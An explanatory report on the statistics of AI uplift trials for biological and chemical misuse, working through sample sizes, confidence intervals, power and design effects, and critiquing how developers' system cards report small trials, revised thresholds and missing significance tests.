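# Sample sizes, uncertainty intervals and statistical power in reported AI uplift trials

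## What an uplift trial measures and the statistics needed to read it

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. "Uplift" is the difference in performance between the two groups. The design comes from medicine, where researchers randomly assign patients to receive a treatment or go without it. AI developers use uplift trials mainly to study misuse, above all whether a model could help someone with modest training make a biological weapon. They publish the results in system cards, the reports on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that accompany its release.

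A developer can also test a model without human participants by giving it exam questions. These tests measure what the model knows, but not what a person would get out of it, which depends on whether the person asks useful questions, notices wrong answers and can act on right ones. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a large laboratory trial, run because nobody knew whether models that beat experts on biology questions would help beginners at the bench. The trial found no significant improvement in completion of the main sequence of tasks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given wrong advice. The comparison between groups could not have shown this by itself, because it measures only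 the combined effect of the model, the person and the task.

### How a trial runs

Trials of misuse cannot recruit actual attackers. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift trials, and report that misuse trials rely on stand-ins such as students or professionals, whose motives differ from an attacker's. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Anthropic's trial of its model Claude Mythos Preview, described in an April 2026 system card, used PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defence. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, an early study of GPT-4, had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. The choice of participants determines whose uplift a trial measures,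 so a gain among undergraduates is weak evidence about a gain among virologists.

Next the organisers split the participants into groups, called arms. They should do this at random, because if people chose their own arm, the keenest users of AI might crowd into one of them, and nobody could separate the effect of their enthusiasm from the effect of the model. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, including ones nobody thought to measure. In a small trial, though, two unusually gifted biologists can easily land in the same arm of nine, and much of the statistics below allows for that kind of luck. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician assign 76 people to one arm and 77 to the other, using a public source of random numbers. Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), calls its trial of those models "controlled" but does not state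 how it formed the groups.

People in the control arm usually work with the internet alone. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that the fair comparison for a model is the most accessible alternative, which for most people is the internet. To keep AI out of this arm, Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, but 4 of the 76 people in their control arm still admitted to occasional use of AI tools. Excluding those four changed none of their conclusions, but more AI use in the control arm would make the arms more alike and hide part of the uplift.

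People in the model arm get the same internet access plus the model, often a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse dangerous requests, because the developer wants to know the most that the model could contribute. Some trials drop the arm without AI and compare two models. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, participants had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

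Time limits vary widely. Anthropic gave participants in the Claude 4 trial up to two days to write a plan. Hong and colleagues ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with real materials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that such studies can take months to plan and run, which partly explains why arms are so often small.

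Graders mark the work at the end, ideally without knowing which arm it came from. Hong and colleagues mixed the samples from both arms before assessing them. Participants can't be blinded in the same way because they know whether they have a chatbot, and Paskov and colleagues point out that participants' expectations of AI may then affect the result.

### What the result is for

Developers use the result to decide on safeguards. Anthropic's internal rules of 2025 required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. In the Claude 4 trial, which had 8 to 10 people per group, participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control arm, and participants with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 fell below the ASL-3 threshold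 but could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached it. Biosecurity experts' conversations with the models also supported these conclusions, so the decision did not rest on the trial alone. Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 without them.

Anthropic distinguishes evaluations that rule a capability in from those that rule it out. Ruling a capability in requires good evidence that the uplift is large, while ruling it out requires good evidence that the uplift is small, below a "rule-out threshold". A trial too small to detect a large uplift cannot provide evidence for ruling a capability out, even if the uplift it measures is small.

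Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI developers as of mid-2025, lists an uplift trial only for Anthropic.

### Scores, successes and critical failures

Graders can record the outcome as a rubric score, success or failure, or a count of critical failures, and the choice can change what a trial appears to show.

A rubric score adds up marks for the parts of a task, so it gives credit for partial work. This suits a small trial because each participant contributes a graded score instead of a yes or no. But a score has no fixed meaning outside its rubric. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, note that Anthropic did not publish the rubric for its Claude 4 trial, and without it an outsider can hardly tell what a plan's score of 63% means.

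A success-or-failure outcome is easier to interpret, but it counts someone who failed at the last step the same as someone who never began. Hong and colleagues counted who completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, with 4 of 77 people succeeding in the model arm and 5 of 76 in the control arm. When they broke the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the model arm had completed 21 of them, a pattern the success rates did not show.

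A critical failure is an error that graders judge would by itself make a participant's plan fail. In the Mythos Preview trial, graders checked each written protocol for 18 possible critical failures. Anthropic reports an average of 4.3 critical failures for participants using Mythos Preview and 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. It had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as notable. That threshold applies only to the model arm and is fixed, so it doesn't depend on the control arm's results.

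Rubric scores and success rates can give very different estimates of uplift. In the Claude 4 trial, participants with Opus 4 averaged 63% on the rubric, against 25% in the control arm, but every participant in the trial had critical failures. If Anthropic had recorded only success or failure, it would presumably have found no successes in any arm, and so no uplift.

### Differences and ratios

Suppose the control arm averages 30% and the model arm 42%. The difference is 12 percentage points, and the uplift ratio is 1.4. Both are correct, but they can leave very different impressions. A rise from 5% to 17% is also 12 points, but the ratio is 3.4. Starting from 70%, a ratio of 1.4 would mean a rise of 28 points, to 98%.

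Ratios therefore depend heavily on the control arm's score. One or two lucky participants can change the ratio a lot if that score is close to zero, while a high score makes large ratios impossible. Ho and Berg use the Claude 4 trial as an example. Anthropic said that a fivefold uplift would create significant additional risk, but the control arm scored 25%, and five times that is 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%. For critical failures, where fewer is better, the ratio falls below 1 when the model helps.

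### Nine people in each arm

In our invented trial, each of those two arms has nine people, and the average scores are 30% and 42%. Our calculations assume that participants worked independently and that scores in both arms follow a bell-shaped curve with the same spread.

Suppose the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their mean, is 15 points in each arm. On a bell-shaped curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean, so roughly six of the nine people in the control arm would score between 15% and 45%. Recruiting more people would not shrink the standard deviation, because it describes how much people differ.

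The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the trial with fresh participants. For a mean, it is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people:

15 ÷ √9 = 5 points

The difference between the arms inherits the error of both means:

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points

The measured difference is 12 points, and chance alone would typically move it by about 7 points. That error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so halving it takes four times as many people.

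A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The method behind a 95% interval covers the true value in 95% of repetitions. With two arms of nine, the interval extends 2.12 standard errors either side of the estimate (large trials use 1.96; the extra allows for having estimated the spread from so few people):

12 ± 2.12 × 7.07 ≈ 12 ± 15, or from −3 to 27 points

Strictly, the 95% is how often intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference over many trials, not the chance that this one does. For most purposes, a reader can treat the interval as the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

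These quantities are easy to confuse because all of them can follow a ± sign. The result for the nine people in the model arm can correctly be written as 42% ± 15% (standard deviation), 42% ± 5% (standard error) or 42% ± 12% (95% interval for the mean).

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the model in fact made no difference. Here it is about 0.11, counting differences in either direction. People often misread it as the probability that the model is useless. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which in this test happens exactly when the 95% interval excludes zero. This interval includes zero, so the result is not significant and is usually called a null result.

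A null result of this kind rules out little. The data are consistent with a true difference of zero, but also with a difference of 27 percentage points, which would raise a control score of 30% to 57%, or 1.9 times as high. The control score is itself uncertain, so the range of plausible ratios is wider still. A developer who ran this trial could truthfully report no statistically significant uplift even if the model nearly doubled people's scores.

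A result can also cross the 0.05 significance threshold when the estimated effect barely changes. In one laboratory task, cell culture, Hong and colleagues found success rates of 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, and a p-value of 0.059. When they counted only participants who had kept up their attendance, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% and the p-value fell to 0.025, although the ratio of the rates rose only from 1.25 to 1.28. Neither p-value is sufficient on its own, and the smaller comparison is also weaker in one respect, because dropping people after random assignment can unbalance the arms.

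Statistical power is the probability that a trial gives a significant result when a true effect of a given size exists. If the invented model really does add 12 points, the trial would reach significance in only about 36% of repetitions. The other 64% would be false negatives, meaning null results despite a real effect.

Power increases with the number of people and the size of the effect, and decreases as scores become more spread out. When the outcome is success or failure, power also depends on the success rate, which is hard to predict. Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and planned for 90% power with about 75 people per arm. The actual rates were 6.6% without models and 5.2% with them. They later calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (the number who succeed divided by the number who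 fail). Their trial, with 153 participants, had no more power to detect that doubling than the invented trial, with 18, has to detect its 12-point effect.

Anyone who meets a result like the invented one in a system card can start with three questions.

Nine people in an arm is few even for this field. Across the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median was 110 participants in total. Small numbers also draw criticism outside uplift trials. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later Anthropic decision, accepts the company's conclusion but objects that it relies on the judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts.

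How wide is the interval around the effect? Here it spans 30 points, as much as the control arm's entire average score.

By our calculation, under the same assumptions, a trial of this size would have at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true difference were about 21 points or more, a rise from 30% to at least 51%.

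## How many people took part in developers' trials and what was reported

Anthropic's published biology trials typically have about nine people in each arm. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed only Anthropic's Claude 4 trial. It wrote "None" for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. For the Claude 4 trial, Anthropic contracted participants through the firms SepalAI and Mercor, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans.

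The Institute presumably counted only trials of recent models with published results, so a company marked "None" may still have tested people. OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study, with 100 participants, in 2024, and Meta had mentioned a trial with novices for a Llama model without giving results. The "None" entries also don't cover anything the six companies have published since July 2025.

Anthropic reported trials with human participants in at least four more system cards between November 2025 and June 2026, but in July 2026 it released a model without running any such trials. The table lists the trials from those system cards and the earlier ones.

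| Model and date of card | Task | People per arm | Control | Interval, test or p-value in text or caption | Power calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, 2025 (as summarised by the Future of Life Institute) | Biology: acquisition plan | 8–10 | Basic internet resources | Not in the summary | Not in the summary |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, 2025 (as reported in the Opus 4.5 card) | Virology protocol | Not given | A separate control arm for each trial | None | None |
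| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Virology protocol | 10 with the model, 11 without (sizes published in April 2026) | Internet only | None | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Creative biology | 20 in total, split not given | Internet only | "No statistically significant difference" between two models; no test named | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Virology protocol | 10 with the model (size published in April 2026); control not given | Control arm, resources not described | "Significantly fewer" critical failures; no test named | None |
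| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Virology protocol | 12 with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6, 6 without a model | Internet only | "Significantly better" than control; no test named | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Biology scenario | 10 | None described | None | None |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Chemistry | 7 with the model, 3 without | Internet only | "Significant uplift"; no test named | None |
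| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Biology scenario | Five teams of three | None described | None | None |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | No trial | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (position in July 2025 only) | No trial listed | – | – | – | – |

Anthropic charts several of these trials, but no caption in the Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview cards defines an error bar. An undefined error bar, like an unexplained ± sign, could show a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval.

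### The Claude Opus 4.5 trial

In the trial that Anthropic reported in November 2025, people with PhD-level expertise had four days to write a step-by-step laboratory protocol in virology, either with Opus 4.5 or with the internet alone. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model might need safeguards at AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4). That level concerns models that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources.

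Anthropic had set two thresholds beforehand and would have treated crossing either one as an important signal. The model arm's mean score had to be more than twice the control arm's, or its participants had to average fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. Participants with Opus 4.5 had a mean score of 0.668, 1.97 times the control arm's, and averaged 5.8 critical failures, so the trial crossed neither threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model did not merit ASL-4 safeguards, after also considering automated tests and conversations with outside experts.

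The score ratio was 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Anthropic's text does not give the control arm's mean, but the ratio implies that it was about 0.34, so the arm with the model needed a mean of about 0.678 to reach the threshold. By our calculation, the ratio would have reached 2 if one of the ten people with the model had scored about 10 percentage points higher, or if one of the eleven people in the control arm had scored about 6 points lower. The true ratio may still have been well below 2, but a trial of this size cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. Readers could not see this in November 2025 because Anthropic did not state the arm sizes in the text of the card. It published them five months later, in the card for Mythos Preview.

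By then the result had also changed. In the Opus 4.6 card of February 2026, Anthropic reported an average score of 0.61 and 5.6 critical failures for the Opus 4.5 arm, down from 0.668 and 5.8 in the original card. The figures for the older Opus 4 trial were the same in both cards, apart from rounding. Anthropic might have regraded the protocols or corrected an error, but its account of the trial does not explain the difference. If the control arm's mean stayed at 0.34, the new score is about 1.8 times that. The revision lowered the mean score by almost six percentage points, while the original result had been about one point short of the threshold.

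Anthropic also compared Opus 4.5 with two predecessors on the same kind of task. Participants with Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.403, or 1.32 times their control arm, with 9.57 critical failures. Those with Opus 4 averaged 0.498, or 1.82 times their control arm, with 8.36 critical failures. Each trial had its own control arm, so differences between the ratios don't reflect model improvement alone. By our calculation, the control means were about 0.31 in the Sonnet 3.7 trial, 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial and 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial. Control participants had no model, so this variation must come from the people, the time limits or other trial conditions.

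The ratio depends heavily on the choice of control arm. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the control mean from the Opus 4 trial would give a ratio of about 2.4, well above the threshold. Anthropic reasonably calculated each ratio within its own trial instead, because both arms had two days for the task in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial. This makes the ratios fairer, but each one is then also affected by chance variation among the ten or so people in its own control arm.

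### More reliance on trials in February 2026

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored too high on most automated tests for them to help rule out ASL-4 capabilities any longer. The company said it therefore relied mainly on uplift trials and on expert red-teaming, in which specialists question a model to probe for dangerous help.

The first of the two trials in that card tested creative biology. Twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological workflows, and several experts graded each report. Anthropic decided in advance to be concerned only if the model arm did significantly better than the control arm and some participants fully succeeded. The model arm scored roughly twice as high as the control arm. Anthropic reported that the difference between people using Opus 4.6 and those using the older Opus 4.5 was not statistically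 significant.

But the criterion compared the model arm with the control arm, and Anthropic does not report a significance test for that comparison, so readers can't judge whether the twofold difference could be due to chance. Anthropic's conclusion can still hold because the second condition was not met. The graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

The group sizes are also unclear. Anthropic describes splitting the twenty people into one group with "the model" and one without, but it reports results for two models. Each group might have had only six or seven people if the twenty included users of both models, or ten if the Opus 4.5 users came from an earlier trial.

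In the second trial, which repeated the virology task, the arm with Opus 4.6 averaged a score of 0.52 and 6.6 critical failures. Both results were worse than those of the arm with Opus 4.5, although Anthropic called the newer model its strongest in biology to date. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.6 groups had three days and the Opus 4.5 groups had four. But the later Mythos Preview card says everyone had 16 hours of working time, so the extra day probably explains little unless the breaks helped. A group of ten people who happened to be weaker at the task would produce the same result.

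In its summary of this trial, Anthropic wrote that the model-assisted groups made "significantly fewer" critical failures. It did not name a statistical test or give the control arm's number of failures in the text, so it is unclear whether "significantly" means statistically significant or just substantially.

Anthropic also lowered the threshold for this task from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8. After consulting experts, it thought the lower figure better represented the obstacles people face when they take a written protocol into a laboratory. Anthropic no longer mentions a doubling of the score in its account of the new threshold. Two months later, participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, which was low enough to cross the old threshold but far above the new one.

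The change is defensible. Anthropic had said in November that it might revise the threshold, since even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable, and it announced the new figure before publishing any result for Mythos Preview. But fixing a threshold in advance is supposed to stop a developer from choosing the standard that suits its result, and that protection is weaker if the developer can change the threshold between models.

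### Three people in a control arm

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also reported a second trial, separate from the virology one, in which ten biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence used the model for up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a biological scenario. Anthropic describes no control arm. Outside experts graded how much the model seemed to have helped with each plan and whether the plan could work. No participant produced a credible plan that clearly owed a lot to the model, with results that stood out from those of earlier models. Anthropic would have considered the capability notable if even one had.

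Because this trial had no control arm, it did not measure uplift directly. The graders had to guess what the same person would have written without the model. The threshold also depends on the single best plan, so the chance of reaching it depends on how many people take part. If one biologist in twenty could produce a plan that meets the threshold with the model's help, and participants work independently, we calculate that a group of ten would contain no such person about 60% of the time.

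Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, distinguishes between two levels of chemical and biological risk. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons, while one at CB-2 could replace the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. By June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

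The human evidence behind that judgement included a chemistry trial in which seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. Outside experts graded the work. Anthropic reports that the uplift clustered around "moderate" and that the model gave "significant uplift" over the control group, but it does not report scores for either group, an uncertainty interval or a statistical test. Anthropic had run no chemical evaluations of its own for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

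A trial with ten people can produce a statistically significant result, but only if the scores in the two arms hardly overlap. One common test compares each person who had the model with each person who didn't, and counts how often the one with the model scored higher. With seven people in one arm and three in the other, there are 21 such pairs. By our calculation, assuming no ties, the two-sided p-value falls below 0.05 only if the person with the model scored higher in at least 20 of them. That may well have happened here, and it would be quite a striking result, but Anthropic does not publish the scores needed to check.

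Having only three controls also makes the size of the effect very uncertain. If the standard deviation is 15 points, as assumed for the invented trial above, the 95% interval would extend about 24 points either side of the estimate with seven people in one arm and three in the other, and about 15 points with nine in each.

The biology scenario trial for Mythos 5 had five teams, and Anthropic again describes no control arm. Each team had a PhD biologist, someone with operational expertise and an experienced user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most parts of the task, but the experts who stress-tested their plans found critical gaps in every plan. Self-reported uplift is weaker evidence than a comparison between arms, because people who enjoyed working with a model may overestimate how much it helped them.

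### Evidence that replaced the trials

Anthropic ran the virology protocol trial for Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but does not list it among the evaluations for Mythos 5 or explain why. One likely reason is that the result could no longer change a decision. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic classed the trial as evidence about known weapons, and it assumed by default that Mythos 5 could help with those.

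Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in a different kind of exercise, which it described as the strongest sign of CB-2 capabilities from any single evaluation. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Three of the six biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three teams with one, and Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

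Every team had the model, so the exercise compares generalists with specialists and does not directly measure uplift. In its interpretation, Anthropic assumes that the specialists would have won without the model, which is plausible but was not tested. Six teams is also a very small sample. By our calculation, generalist teams would have taken the top two places one time in five if the ranking were random.

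Anthropic had expert graders estimate how long the teams' work would have taken without AI, rather than measuring it with a control arm. Their estimates ranged from 40 to 95 working days and averaged 72.5.

Anthropic also watches for dangerous capabilities in AI research, and it surveyed its own staff to measure uplift there. In November 2025, 18 employees who used Opus 4.5 heavily estimated how much it had raised their productivity. The median estimate was 100% and the mean was 220%, so a few very high estimates must have pulled up the mean. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees chosen more broadly. Their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%.

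In the second survey, Anthropic also asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. Five of the 16 respondents initially said it probably could or already did. Anthropic contacted all five because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this. It found that each had either been thinking of an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. The card's summary of the results gives the figure as 0 of 16.

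The five who said yes may well have misunderstood the question, but some of the 11 who said no could have misunderstood it too, and Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with them. Rechecking only the yes answers can only lower the number of yes answers. In a survey of 16 people, changing five answers is enough to reduce the share who said yes from almost a third to zero.

Anthropic ran no uplift trials or expert red-teaming for Opus 5 in July 2026. It said it used only automated tests because the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on those tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still considered Mythos 5 the stronger model for this kind of work, partly because Opus 5 tended to get stuck checking its own output unproductively. The conclusion that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2 therefore depends on the earlier conclusion about Mythos 5, which Anthropic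 had already called unclear.

Skipping human trials is sensible for a model that adds little, because they take time and money. By the same reasoning, a more capable model needs new trials. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a model that advances the frontier in problem-solving and has improved at novel scientific reasoning. An outside reviewer complained that the risk assessment for this model relied on perhaps fewer than ten experts.

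Where Anthropic gives their size, the control arms in the table also shrank while its decisions were becoming closer calls. They went from eleven people with Opus 4.5 to six with Mythos Preview and three with Mythos 5. The tasks differed, so the comparison is loose.

### How these sizes compare with other studies

The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants. They ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000, and three had more than 1,000. The largest of the Anthropic trials with known sizes, the virology trial for Mythos Preview, had 28 people in three arms, about a quarter of that median. The chemistry trial and the scenario trial with Mythos Preview had ten people each. By our calculation, a trial with two arms of 55 people has a standard error about 2.3 times smaller than one with two arms of ten, if scores are equally spread out in both.

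Not every trial should be expected to match the median. Only six of the 16 studies focused on biology, and others dealt with software engineering, medicine or the social sciences, where participants may be much easier to find. The studies were also not a random sample. Paskov and colleagues contacted 53 researchers and interviewed the 16 who agreed, only one of whom worked at an AI company. Company trials are likely to be underrepresented, and if they tend to be small, the median across all uplift studies would be lower.

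Biologists with doctorates are scarcer and more expensive than students, and asking each for 16 hours of work limits how many a developer can recruit. OpenAI nevertheless recruited 50 for its GPT-4 study. A developer willing to pay could probably recruit 25 per arm. Arms of that size would be most useful when a result is close to a threshold, as 1.97 was to 2.

Fifteen of the 16 studies in the interviews were randomised trials with at least one arm that had a model and one that did not. Anthropic's two scenario trials would not have met that description because they had no control arms. This is a more basic problem than their size, because adding more participants with the model would estimate more precisely how well people do with it, but would not measure how well they do without it.

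### What the better cards get right

Anthropic has published more about its trials than the July 2025 comparison found at any other company, and some of its reporting is good. The Mythos Preview card gives the size of every arm in the virology trial, the hours each person had, the number of points in the rubric and the threshold for concern. It also supplies the sizes missing from the Opus 4.5 card, with a caution that the groups worked under different conditions. The Opus 4.5 card lists both thresholds next to the results, including the one the model nearly crossed. The Opus 4.6 card gives the old and new thresholds for critical failures and explains the change.

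The Mythos 5 card gives less numerical detail but describes the model's weaknesses and the uncertainty of the final judgement in unusually frank terms. It also states that the chemistry trial had only three controls, so the comparison can show little.

Paskov and colleagues observe that published uplift studies often leave out important details of their methods because of safety concerns, and they cite Anthropic as an example. Those concerns are a good reason to withhold a full rubric for a virology protocol, which could help someone cause harm, but not the number of people in each arm. Anthropic evidently agrees, since it has published that number for some trials and not for others.

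Anthropic's text also gives no standard deviation for either arm of the Opus 4.5 trial. To work out an interval for the difference between two arms, an outsider needs the mean, the standard deviation and the number of people in each. The numbers of people are now public, and the control arm's mean can be calculated from the published ratio, although the later revision leaves some doubt about which score to use for the model arm.

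## What counts as one observation

The formula given earlier for the standard error of a mean is right only if the observations are independent, but in an uplift trial one person usually produces more than one number. People answer dozens of questions, several graders mark the same plan, or a rubric splits a plan into many small checks. When Anthropic had more than a dozen experts probe Claude Mythos Preview, each scored eight aspects of its ability, so the hundred or so scores came from only a dozen or so people.

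In most uplift trials, one observation, which statisticians call the "unit of analysis", should be a person, or a team if people work together, as they did in RAND's 2024 study. The five three-person teams in Anthropic's scenario trial for Mythos 5 are five observations, even though fifteen people took part. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, because skill at searching the literature or a misunderstanding of the instructions will affect most of them. A person's fiftieth answer therefore adds much less information than a first answer from someone new.

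### The design effect

A standard formula gives the cost of repeated answers when each person works in only one arm:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

Here m is the number of answers per person, and the correlation is the share of the total variation in answers that comes from differences between people. The effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent answers that would provide as much information as the answers collected.

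Suppose 10 people answer 50 questions each, and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 500 answers carry about as much information as 46 independent ones. If half the answers are correct, treating all 500 as independent gives a 95% interval of about 4 percentage points either side of 50%. Using 46 instead widens it to about 14 points either side, and allowing for having only 10 people widens it somewhat more.

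Asking each person more questions soon stops helping. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, ten people can never provide more information than 50 independent answers would, however many questions they answer. Fifty people answering ten questions each would produce 500 answers, equivalent to about 179 independent ones.

The effective sample size depends heavily on the correlation between answers from the same person, which developers rarely publish. If that correlation is 0.05, 500 answers from ten people provide about as much information as 145 independent answers. If it is 0.5, they provide about as much as 20.

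### Ten people and hundreds of answers

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of computer-based tasks. For each task, a participant had either a choice of AI models or the internet alone. The main result is that people with models were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

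That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer, so it is larger than the ratio of the accuracies. Accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues also found that novices with models beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 on the virology questions. Models alone often did better than the people using them.

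The study by Zhang and colleagues had two cohorts. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, switching between the two conditions from one task to the next. Another 47 people, who had a technical background and could program, mostly did one long coding task each, in one condition only. From the paper's table of tasks, we calculate that the cohort of ten made about 394 attempts and the cohort of 47 about 60. Ten of the 57 participants therefore made about 87% of the attempts. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier trials for "extremely small sample sizes" of 8 to 10 people, which is about the size of the group that supplied most of their own data.

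The design effect above would be too pessimistic here, because those ten people worked in both conditions. A capable person scores higher both with and without a model, so differences in general ability largely cancel out of the comparison. Variation in the benefit does not, however. If models help some people a great deal and others hardly at all, the average benefit among ten people could be far from the average among novices in general, and asking them more questions would not fix that.

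The paper does not describe the statistical model behind the published interval, so readers cannot tell whether the interval allows for this. For other outcomes, such as the length of answers, Zhang and colleagues used models with a separate baseline for each person and, optionally, a separate benefit from AI. If a model failed to fit, they dropped the individual benefit, in effect assuming that AI helps everyone equally. One of their fallback methods could treat one person's answers to different questions as independent.

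The paper may have analysed accuracy in a similar way. It describes the 5% and 17% as adjusted for variability, and they can't be plain averages, because people with models averaged between 25% and 42% on the five question sets whose means appear in the text. The adjustment could account for differences between questions, between people or both, so the interval may reflect the number of people fully, partly or not at all.

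Suppose the benefit varies between people, with about two-thirds having an odds ratio between half and double the average, and the published interval ignores this variation entirely. If all the data came from the cohort of ten, the corrected interval would run from roughly 2 to 9. We could still conclude that models helped these novices, but the size of the benefit would be much less certain than the published interval implies.

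A much simpler check would need only ten pairs of numbers, each person's accuracy with and without models. If all ten people did better with models, the two-sided p-value would be 0.002, however strongly each person's answers were correlated. If nine did better, it would be about 0.02, and if eight did, about 0.11. This check assumes that the questions were similarly difficult in both conditions.

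The same issue affects two other results in the paper. People with models did better on seven of the eight task sets, but the same ten people apparently worked on six of those sets, so the eight comparisons are not independent. The paper also reports that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. The percentages in that part of the analysis fit a total of 77 participants with models and 68 without, but only 57 people took part. Perhaps people were counted once for each task set they worked on. If so, the 89.6% refers to 69 of 77 combinations of person and task set, and the percentage of people could be higher or lower.

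### The Mythos Preview virology trial

In the virology trial for Mythos Preview, graders scored each protocol on a 96-point rubric and checked it for critical failures. Anthropic also ran the model five times as an agent, with software tools and no human participant. Anthropic included the earlier Opus 4.5 trial for comparison.

| Arm | Size | Days allowed | Mean critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
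| Internet only | 6 people | Not stated | Not in the text |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 3 | 6.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 12 people | 3 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 runs | – | 4.0 |
| Opus 4.5, earlier trial | 10 people | 4 | 5.6 |
| Internet only, earlier trial | 11 people | 4 | Not in the text |

Every published arm mean was well above the benchmark of 1.8. The best protocols from the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 arms each had two critical failures. No participant produced a complete protocol, and all but two had at least four critical failures.

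Anthropic gives no test, p-value or interval for its claim that people with Mythos Preview produced "significantly better protocols" than the control arm. The control arm's mean appears only in a chart, and secondary accounts report it on two different scales, so their figures can't be checked against each other. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, puts the mean at ten critical failures, but he was probably rounding loosely, because his figure of five for "Opus" is lower than the mean for either Opus model. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, puts it at 0.27 of the rubric's points.

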